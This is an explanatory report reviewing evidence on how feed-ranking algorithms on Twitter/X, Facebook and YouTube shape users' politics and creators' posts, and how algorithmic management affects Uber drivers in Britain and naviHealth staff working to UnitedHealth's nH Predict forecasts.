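For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithmic and chronological feeds for 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts from each person's algorithmic feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Users then viewed all the posts in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

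Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm selected angrier and more partisan posts. They report the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings normally vary. The algorithm's posts scored 0.47 SD higher on expressed anger, and 0.24 SD higher on both partisanship and hostility towards political opponents. After reading them, users felt 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents.

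Twitter users preferred the algorithm's posts to those in the chronological feed by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they valued its political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. Time spent is therefore a poor measure of what people say they want, at least in politics.

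Milli and colleagues also built a third feed by taking the roughly twenty posts each user had rated and putting the ones she wanted first. It contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it dropped posts from the user's opponents and posts attacking her own side. Attacks on her opponents remained about as common. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore narrow what people read. With only twenty posts to choose from, though, it is hard to tell whether users would have welcomed more civil posts from the other side.

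*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in the autumn of 2024. The researchers asked 715 American users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. They compared the two using rank correlations, which run from 1 when two orderings match to −1 when one reverses the other. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts.

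The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. Users underestimated the mismatch, and on average both Democrats and Republicans thought the algorithm promoted values somewhat like their own.

Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less, and those Democrats replied to leaned slightly against their values. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who replies to a post to object to it may be shown more posts to object to. Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet run a causal test of this loop. Their own data on it are limited to 961 usable likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

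A user in such a loop may not have changed. The software may have mistaken her annoyance for interest, which is a failure of the proxy. To find out whether feeds alter people's attitudes, researchers have to change the feed and measure those attitudes later.

### Switching the algorithm off and on

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest effort of this kind on both platforms during the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change in measurements taken up to three months after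 the start.

Two other experiments from the collaboration had similar results. Showing people less content from like-minded sources did not change their attitudes, and neither did showing them fewer reshared posts, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. Garcia's (2023) *Nature* commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the findings show the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing their feeds.

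However, the chronological-feed experiment removed the algorithm for people already used to it. If the algorithm has its main effect early and that effect lasts, removing it later would change little. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by switching an algorithm on as well as off.

In the summer of 2023, researchers paid active American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had previously used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who had to switch feeds and those who did not.

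| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

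All the effects of switching on are statistically significant except the last, which narrowly misses significance, and none of the effects of switching off are significant. When Gauthier and colleagues combined every question about policy and current events, switching on moved opinion 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, while switching off moved it by 0.02 SD, indistinguishable from zero. The switching-off group was three times the size of the other, so a shortage of participants can't explain its lack of a significant effect.

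Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the difference to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many posts from news organisations. Some users began to follow the conservative activists they saw, and those accounts stayed on their lists, so switching the algorithm off would not remove them. Among participants whose feeds the researchers could record, seven weeks on the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts in the chronological feed by 9 percentage points.

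The published averages fit this account. Anti-Zelensky sentiment was 33 per cent among people who stayed on the chronological feed, and 41 per cent among both those who switched to the algorithm and those who had been on it all along. On this question, newcomers seem to have matched established users after seven weeks. But people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained after adjustments for such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues cannot rule out that people who pick their own feed also react differently to what they see.

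The list of followed accounts works much like the hidden interests in the causal diagrams, because today's recommendations change the list and the list changes tomorrow's feed. This is good evidence that a deployed feed can have lasting effects on its users, but not that X's software learned to produce those effects because they increased engagement. Engagement rose by 0.14 SD when the algorithm was turned on, but the algorithm also promoted posts with almost five times as many likes on average, which could explain the increase without any change in users' politics.

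### Why the results differ

Switching feeds changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed users less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content. An experiment that moves only one kind of post up or down the feed avoids this problem.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the algorithmic feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and marked posts that had at least four. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the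 next week, it moved marked posts down in one group's feeds and added more of them to another group's. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order.

Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer of the marked posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that Americans' feelings about the other party normally take about three years to change that much. The estimates are imprecise enough that either effect could be close to zero or about twice as large.

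The posts also changed people's moods. In short surveys in the feed, anger fell or rose by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, but the survey after the experiment showed no lasting difference in emotions. Across all groups, 74 per cent of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. Someone who controls the order of posts can therefore shift people's feelings without most of them noticing.

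This is consistent with the finding that X's own algorithm left hostility between the parties unchanged. The extension removed about 91 per cent of users' exposure to the marked posts, a much more concentrated change than switching between X's two feeds. The results also depend on what researchers measure. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party are long-standing and harder to change than opinions about recent news. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about party loyalty and dislike of the other party, they would have reported that X's algorithm has no political effect.

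Some of the disagreement may also come from differences between the platforms. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, and the change in opinion seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, who were already more receptive to them. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an experiment from before Elon Musk owned the company, run by Twitter's own team and academics with about two million users. It found that the algorithm already favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. A feed that promoted both sides equally might move people in opposite directions and leave average opinion unchanged.

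Piccardi and colleagues also checked whether X gains from hostile posts, and found that neither removing nor adding them significantly affected how long people spent on X, how often they visited or how much they liked and reposted. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile ones got no more than moderate ones. If that is generally true, hostility looks more like a by-product of promoting politics than something platforms have reason to promote. The experiment lasted a week, which is too short to show whether calmer users would come back more or less often over a year.

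All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals and left everyone else's alone, so they miss any effect that works through other people, such as changes in what creators decide to post. They also provide little evidence about why people stay. A user may understand what her feed does and dislike it, but keep using the platform because her friends or customers are there. Nobody has deceived her, so this is closer to incentive capture than to manipulation. Offering her money to leave by herself would show how much she minds losing touch with the others, but not whether she would be glad if everyone left together.

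Leaving a platform altogether does seem to have political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. Gauthier's team suggests this is because deactivation also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, whereas switching to a chronological feed does not.

### Separating the algorithm's push from the user's choice

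Someone who watches one far-right video after another on YouTube may have followed the site's suggestions to them or gone looking for them. Researchers who had bots or volunteers click through YouTube's suggestions found the suggestions biased. Others tracked real viewers for months and found that their viewing of radical videos did not increase. Neither method shows what a given viewer would have watched without the suggestions.

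In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) asked what a user would have watched by following only YouTube's recommendations. They took 125 viewing histories, recorded in 2021 and 2022, from a large panel of Americans. Far-right channels featured heavily in 93, a pattern found in only about 1 per cent of histories. The other 32 were mostly centrist.

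For each watch history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos, so that the recommender had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three watched only recommended videos. One always clicked the top suggestion beside the current video, another picked at random from that list, and the third picked at random from the homepage.

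On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that repeated the person's choices. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for those who had watched the most far-right material. Recommendations did not become more extreme as the sequence went on. In a second experiment, a bot with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Within about 30 videos, far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar, even after a long history, but they stayed longer on the homepage.

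This is strong evidence against the popular claim that YouTube's suggestions lead ordinary viewers towards extremism, at least since 2019, when the company substantially changed its recommender. It is much weaker evidence that YouTube does not change its viewers' tastes, because a bot has no tastes to change. The person's recorded choices may also reflect years of earlier recommendations, and the method counts that influence as her own preference.

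*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* also found that the algorithm favoured posts that were more partisan and matched users' existing views. For 51 far-left participants, posts from far-left accounts they followed were amplified by about 22 per cent. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 43 per cent.

### Long-term engagement and predictable users

In theory, a feed has the strongest incentive to change people when its training rewards engagement over a long period. Companies want users to keep coming back for years, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this goal is too general to help decide which post to show a particular person at a particular moment.

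Companies base that decision on more immediate signals. Milli and colleagues report that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or spending at least two minutes on it. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. Software that ranks posts only by such predictions does not account for longer-term effects.

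The companies themselves look further ahead, running A/B tests in which random groups of users get different versions of the algorithm to find which versions keep people on the platform. This resembles the population-based training that rewarded simulated systems for changing their users, so a version that happened to make people use the platform more habitually could do well in such a test. The field experiments do not show whether this has happened.

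Selecting for retention can also benefit users. Participants at a workshop of 18 experts on seven platforms agreed that companies can improve retention by taking account of surveys that ask people whether a post interests them. A company with a longer horizon may therefore consult its users or reshape them, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

A stronger claim is that platforms make their users more predictable, since predictable people are easier to keep clicking. Better predictions alone would not show this, because a company's predictions should improve anyway as it collects more data on each user and builds better models.

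A fair test of whether feeds trained for long-term engagement make people more predictable would randomly assign people to feeds trained for either short-term or long-term engagement and keep them there for months or years. Everyone would then see the same set of new posts. Researchers would train a new model on equal amounts of data from each group and check which group's clicks it predicted better. If the long-term group were easier to predict, the feed would be the likely cause.

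Outsiders cannot run this test. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the hostile-posts experiment, opens with the complaint that only platforms have the power to study the effects of their ranking. The browser extension partly gets around this, because it can reorder the posts X delivers. But it can't retrain X's software or access the full stock of posts, so the researchers had to use hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

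Gauthier and colleagues could use only the two settings that X already offered. They had to rely on most participants' own reports of whether they had kept to the assigned feed, and X could have altered its algorithm during the seven weeks without telling the researchers. Meta's collaboration with academics shows that a company can let outsiders experiment on its feeds, but its chronological-feed experiment compared algorithmic ranking with none. To learn whether training an algorithm for a longer horizon makes its users more predictable, researchers would need a company to train two algorithms for different horizons and share data on both groups of users.

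## Observation: how creators, publishers and parties adapt to ranking

Outside field experiments, a ranking rule affects the people who write posts as well as those who read them. A post that fits the rule reaches more people and gets more likes and comments, so its author writes more posts like it, and competitors who notice its success copy it. They can do this without knowing the rule. For example, a gardener can start posting more close-ups of roses just because she sees that they do better than her pictures of the whole garden.

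### Learning from likes

Laboratory animals that can press a lever at any time press it more often when it yields more food, because they then lose more by waiting. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people respond to likes in the same way. They analysed the timing of about a million posts by 4,168 people, roughly half of them on Instagram and the rest on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

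The researchers fitted two models to each person's posting times. In the learning model, a person weighs the effort of posting against the likes she misses by waiting, and changes her pace when a post gets more or fewer likes than she has come to expect. In the other, she posts at a steady pace regardless of likes. The learning model fitted the data better for about 70 per cent of Instagram users. When a user's estimated average reward was high, the next post came about 18 per cent sooner than when it was low, a difference of about eight hours. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8 to 18 per cent.

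Someone on holiday might post more and get more likes without one causing the other, so Lindström and colleagues tested the effect of likes in an experiment. They let 176 people post memes as often as they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

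Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied what people post, rather than when they post, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They used 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and half about the forced removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane. A classifier marked tweets that expressed moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish.

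If a user's outrage earned twice the usual number of likes and shares, she expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on her next day of tweeting. This estimate controls for how much she tweeted and the feedback on her other tweets. Brady and colleagues argue that such small effects can add up over time. But the effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer. They may already have learned what their followers reward. If so, the growth in outrage eventually slows.

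Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. As the task went on, they more often chose whichever kind of tweet earned more likes, outraged or neutral. The experiments don't show how much people care about likes on their own accounts, because the task told them to pursue likes. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone felt angrier, and they suggest that people may come to express more outrage than they feel.

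Neither study observed a ranking algorithm. Likes come from readers, but ranking affects how many readers see a post, so a new ranking rule can change an author's rewards even if readers' tastes stay the same.

### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interaction

Facebook introduced such a rule in January 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would help people interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos, which research had linked to poorer wellbeing. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Facebook also had a further reason, according to internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), described these documents.

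The new measure was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The company scored its success in points:

- A like earned 1 point.
- An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5.
- A significant comment or a message earned 30.

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The algorithm also favoured a post if it predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

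These weights are the same for friendly and furious comments. In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his company's posts, a list of things white people are "guilty of saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all those comments counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers.

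By the company's measures, the change partly worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. People also found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

### What publishers and parties told the company

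Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He said the algorithm also favoured junk science, disturbing news and gross images, while BuzzFeed's articles about animals and self-care did poorly. He had a stake in the matter, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook and had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Over the same period, traffic fell by 46 per cent at Breitbart and by 53 per cent at Topix, a site known for its local forums. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that the change had finally convinced them they could not rely on Facebook for readers.

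In an internal report in April 2019, Facebook researchers described similar complaints from European politicians. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to go from 50 to 80 per cent negative posts. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

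This is close to pure incentive capture. The parties did not know the formula, but they knew what it rewarded and roughly why they were writing as they did. They could refuse to write that way, but they would reach a smaller audience. In a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) republished, a social media manager for Razem, a left-wing Polish party, said posts without "blood" would probably reach only the party's own social bubble, and that even most of its voters would never see them.

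According to the internal documents, some European parties said they had changed their policy positions as well as their tone to do better on the platform. If so, the software that ranked posts influenced what parties offered voters. But neither newspaper's account names a party or a position that changed, so this complaint is the least well supported.

The metric also constrained Facebook. The company's ranking had favoured posts that were likely to travel down long chains of reshares. In the spring of 2020, Facebook stopped doing this for posts about civic and health matters. Early tests had shown that the change reduced the spread of false content. A manager, Anna Stepanov, proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it came with a "material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced the metric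 in the name of wellbeing, but protecting it now limited what the company would do for wellbeing. This resembles value capture, though Facebook also had a commercial reason to protect engagement.

### The company's reply and the outside evidence

A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing since long before social media. Another said that if Facebook were the main cause of polarisation, polarisation would be rising wherever Facebook was popular. These are reasonable answers, but to a larger accusation than the parties had made, because an algorithm can make a party's posts nastier without being the main cause of a country's divisions.

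Zuckerberg added that promoting angry content for profit would make no sense, because advertisers do not want to appear beside it. But the complaints could all be true even if nobody at Facebook wanted anger. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, addressed the complaints more directly when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation.

Outside data only partly support the parties' account. The social media analytics firm Sotrender examined Polish parties' posts for the Washington Post. Before 2018, a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well, but afterwards negative posts were more likely to be among the most shared. What spread well therefore seems to have changed as the parties said, but their own posting fits their account less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and Law and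 Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. However, Sotrender looked only at official pages, and its founder noted that much of the parties' online fighting happens elsewhere.

Across a wider group of 12 European countries, parties' Facebook posts were more negative and dramatic before the 2019 European Parliament elections than before those of 2014. Posts that stirred negative emotions or attacked opponents also attracted more engagement. This is consistent with parties adapting to the algorithm. But the 2015 refugee crisis and a surge in support for populist parties also fell between the two elections, and comparing two years can't separate these causes.

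*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that users in the United States shared local Republican parties' posts twice as often as local Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more. The gap opened towards the end of 2018, months after Facebook announced its algorithm change. Reuning cautioned that nobody could identify the cause without access to the algorithm (quoted in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*). The finding is also limited to how often posts were shared, and doesn't show whether the parties changed what they posted.

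Research on news has the same limitation. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) reports that engagement with news rose around the time of the 2018 change, while liberals and conservatives read increasingly different news and its quality fell. The paper leaves open whether the algorithm was connected to these changes. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the 2018 change, and finds an immediate, very large and lasting effect on the share of political posts in people's feeds. This is better evidence of the algorithm's effect on feeds, but it also does not show whether publishers wrote differently.

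Institutions do not always respond to lost rewards as individuals do. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) follows 40 American news organisations over nearly a decade. It attributes a large fall in reactions to further ranking changes. Reactions jumped again in early 2025, when Facebook stopped holding news back. The organisations kept posting at a fairly steady rate throughout, whereas the users studied by Lindström and colleagues posted less often when likes became scarce. A newsroom has a staff and a schedule, and posting a link takes little effort. The organisations might still have changed their headlines or choice of stories, which a count of posts would miss.

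### A model of creators who compete for engagement

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, work out what creators would do if they all responded as well as they could to engagement ranking. Each creator makes one post and chooses how much quality, *q*, and how many tricks, *g*, to put into it. Tricks include sensational headlines and needless offence. In a simple version of their model, a post has

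- engagement of q + g,
- a value to the reader of 1 + q − g, and
- a cost to its creator of q + γg, where γ is less than 1, so tricks are cheaper than quality.

The reader ignores any post whose value to her is below zero. The platform shows her the post with the highest engagement among the rest, and that post's creator receives a prize of 1.

Suppose there are two creators and tricks take no effort (γ = 0). Each adds tricks until the reader is barely willing to read, at g = 1 + q. Engagement is then 1 + 2q, so the post with the higher quality wins. If one creator always chose the same quality, the other could narrowly beat it, so in equilibrium both choose their quality at random between 0 and 1. The winning post has an average quality of 2/3 but is worth nothing to the reader, because the tricks offset all its value.

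If tricks take half as much effort as quality (γ = 0.5), creators have to put some of their effort into tricks. Half the time, each creator now produces a post with no quality. The table compares the averages for the post the reader sees.

| How the platform chooses | Quality | Engagement | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| By engagement, tricks free | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
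| By engagement, tricks at half the cost of quality | 0.14 | 1.19 | 0.08 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that readers can be better off when posts are selected at random than when they are ranked by engagement, even though random selection gives creators no reason to make any effort. This holds whenever readers are alike and get some value from a post made without effort. If readers differ in how well they tolerate tricks, either method can be better for them. Engagement ranking can then even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because each creator aims at a small part of the audience and invests less.

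In the model, quality also falls when tricks take more effort, as the last two rows show. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would no longer waste effort working out how to game them. In this example, though, when tricks become effortless, quality rises from 0.14 to 0.67 but the value to the reader falls from 0.08 to zero.

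Immorlica and colleagues also predict that better posts will contain more tricks, because readers will tolerate more tricks in a better post before giving up on it. To test this, they used ratings that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 Twitter users. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the algorithmic feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But the test uses likes to measure quality, and likes are a form of engagement, so the correlation may mean only that people like angry tweets.

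The most doubtful assumption is that readers know what a post is worth to them before they read it. Clickbait often works because they do not, so real readers may end up reading posts that leave them worse off. Another assumption is that creators know what readers value. The learning experiments suggest how real creators might come close to the same behaviour by trial and error.

### Demand, politics and who stays

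Readers respond to attacks, and likes and anger go together even in Twitter's chronological feed, so the algorithm may partly reflect what audiences want. But audiences want several things at once, and the formula determines which of them count. Facebook's formula gave a publisher 30 points for a significant comment and none when a reader was glad to have read the article. Users wrote more comments than they would have without the change, but many also told the company that their feeds had got worse.

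Political competition is a stronger rival explanation for the parties' behaviour. A party that has just lost power has reasons to attack the government regardless of what Facebook rewards, and Civic Platform's change of tone in 2015 fits this. Parties also had a motive to blame an algorithm for their own choices. But the Polish team gave Facebook a specific figure that reflected badly on the team's own conduct, and parties in several countries independently described the same incentive.

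Posts can also become angrier on average without any author changing, if calmer authors leave or lose their audience while angry ones thrive. The people in Brady and colleagues' study may have sorted themselves similarly, since those who express more outrage may also choose to follow more extreme accounts. In Poland, the far-right Confederation party formed only in late 2018, after the change, so it had no earlier style to change. By 2021 it had more Facebook followers than any other Polish party but only 11 seats in parliament. Its social media manager called the system a "hate algorithm" and said his party was good at emotional messages.

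Facebook gradually reduced the weight of the angry emoji from five points to zero by October 2020. A year later, the Confederation party had noticed little difference in how its posts performed, which suggests that the emoji's extra weight was not the main reason for its success. Comments may still have kept its posts ranked highly, or the party may by then have had enough enthusiastic followers to do well under almost any ranking rule.

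## Observation: workers, insurers and landlords who follow algorithms

A publisher who ignores Facebook's ranking loses readers. A ride-hailing driver who turns down the app's offers loses income, and an insurance company employee who departs from the company's forecasts can lose her job. Both workers are under algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price or monitor work or to discipline workers. Landlords also follow software that recommends rents. Much of the information about these systems comes from lawsuits, so some of it is allegation that no court has tested.

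### Drivers who cannot see the fare

Uber sets passengers' fares and drivers' pay, but it promotes its drivers as independent entrepreneurs. In *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) studied drivers' experiences for nine months and found that the company had significant indirect control over how they worked. Such a company seldom needs to give orders, because it can raise pay where passengers outnumber drivers (surge pricing), cut off drivers with low ratings, or offer a bonus for reaching a target.

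Dubal's *The House Always Wins* describes a driver called Domingo who was one ride short of the 96 that would earn him a $100 bonus. The bonus averaged about a dollar a ride, but with 95 done, the whole $100 depended on the next one, so he had reason to accept almost any trip. Some weeks Uber offered him no bonus, although his friends got one.

Uber drivers in Britain used to know how the company calculated their pay. Fares depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20 per cent and later 25. In February 2023 it began to introduce "dynamic pricing", under which the fare and the driver's pay vary separately, partly according to factors that Uber does not disclose. It also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

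Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, got round this by using data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the records a company holds about them. Through Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that represents gig workers, 258 drivers shared their records of 1.5 million trips made between 2016 and 2024.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
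|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay per hour, counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's pay per hour, leaving out that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber keeps per hour of driving, after the driver's pay | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before the change with the year after. They don't deduct fuel, insurance or repairs. The last row compares longer periods and doesn't deduct Uber's other costs.

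Pay fell by 14 per cent if waiting time is counted as work and by only 3 per cent if it is not, so most of the loss came from waiting. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available, but Uber still pays them only from the moment they accept a trip. Idle drivers therefore cost the company almost nothing, and having many of them helps passengers get a car quickly.

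Uber has said that its share of fares remained stable, and the records show that its mean share stayed at 25 per cent. But the share varied widely between trips, and Uber kept more than half of some fares and lost money on others. Under the old rule, a driver earned more whenever a passenger paid more. After the rule changed, Uber tended to keep a larger share of higher fares, and drivers earned less per minute on those trips.

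Binns and colleagues also tested whether experience still helped drivers guess what a trip would pay. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on another's. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' knowledge much less useful, though I would be wary of the −54.

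In their results, a model trained on 2019 data also scored 0.83 on 2024 data. That would be surprising if the old patterns had vanished, so unstable models may partly explain the collapse. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024 data, which suggests that drivers could learn the new patterns too.

The study cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing because demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing, and drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to volunteer. Still, of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

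Uber drivers know they are making money for the company, but not how it prices their work. They can decline a trip, though some suspect the app punishes them for it. One told researchers that after rejecting two trips and getting no new offers, he would think, "I'd better accept whether it suits me or not". If he believes the app punishes rejections, that belief influences which trips he accepts, even if it is false.

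It is harder to say whether drivers would agree to the terms if they could see them. One driver who complained said Uber replied that he had seen the price and taken it. Another said that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing because they had no other option. Their situation resembles that of the mother who accepts a rich man's terms for the sake of her children's education, except that she knew what the terms were.

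The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, goes further and says that dynamic pay is a continual test of what rates workers will accept. Uber's chief executive gave some grounds for this when he told investors that the company was focusing on targeting trips to drivers based on their preferences and behaviour, "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". But the records do not show Uber paying less to drivers who accept more trips. If anything, drivers whose pay held up had slightly higher acceptance rates than the others.

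Software may calculate each price, but Uber is the principal. The company decided to hide the fares and not to pay drivers for waiting time, and its chief executive describes the targeting as a goal.

### A forecast that staff had to meet

The insurance employee described at the start of this report has real counterparts at naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought for about $2.5 billion. Its nH Predict software compares a patient with about six million others in a database and forecasts how many days of care the patient will need. UnitedHealth has used it for patients in its Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the US government's health insurance for older people.

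For 2023, naviHealth set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the forecast number of days, and those who missed it risked discipline, according to internal documents described in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers.

For a patient with a forecast of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average of an employee's cases, she could give one patient more time, but only by giving others less. Either way, she has little room to act on information about a patient that the software lacks. The target could also make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. If staff end stays when the software predicts, the predictions will look correct in the records, and a model retrained on those records would learn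 from the effects of its own forecasts.

The lawsuit began in November 2023. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, had broken his leg and ankle the year before. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that the company knew that about 90 per cent of such denials were overturned on appeal, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

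The 90 per cent is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but many people have since wrongly repeated it as the software's error rate. Out of 10,000 denials, those figures imply 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 9,980, and patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The figures are better evidence of how rarely patients contest a decision, and an insurer can save money on wrong denials as long as that remains true.

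Federal investigators' figures suggest that the problem is wider than one piece of software. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage plans reversed about 95 per cent of the denials of nursing-home stays that patients appealed, and 97 per cent of those where naviHealth had handled the request. The difference is small, so insurers evidently make many denials that they can't defend, with or without nH Predict.

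UnitedHealth is contesting the lawsuit and says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a judge allowed the claims for breach of contract to go ahead. In March 2026, another judge ordered the company to hand over information about how it built nH Predict, whether it meant the software to replace doctors, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. Through the summer, the case moved towards a decision on whether the families can sue on behalf of all affected patients. No court has yet found that anyone wrongly lost care because of the software.

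If the reports about the target are right, the employees knew what management wanted and risked discipline if they refused. They may not have known whether the forecast was used to help patients recover or to reduce the company's costs. The patients had a right to appeal, but hardly any used it. Few patients would knowingly agree to have their treatment ended based on an average if their own doctor disagreed.

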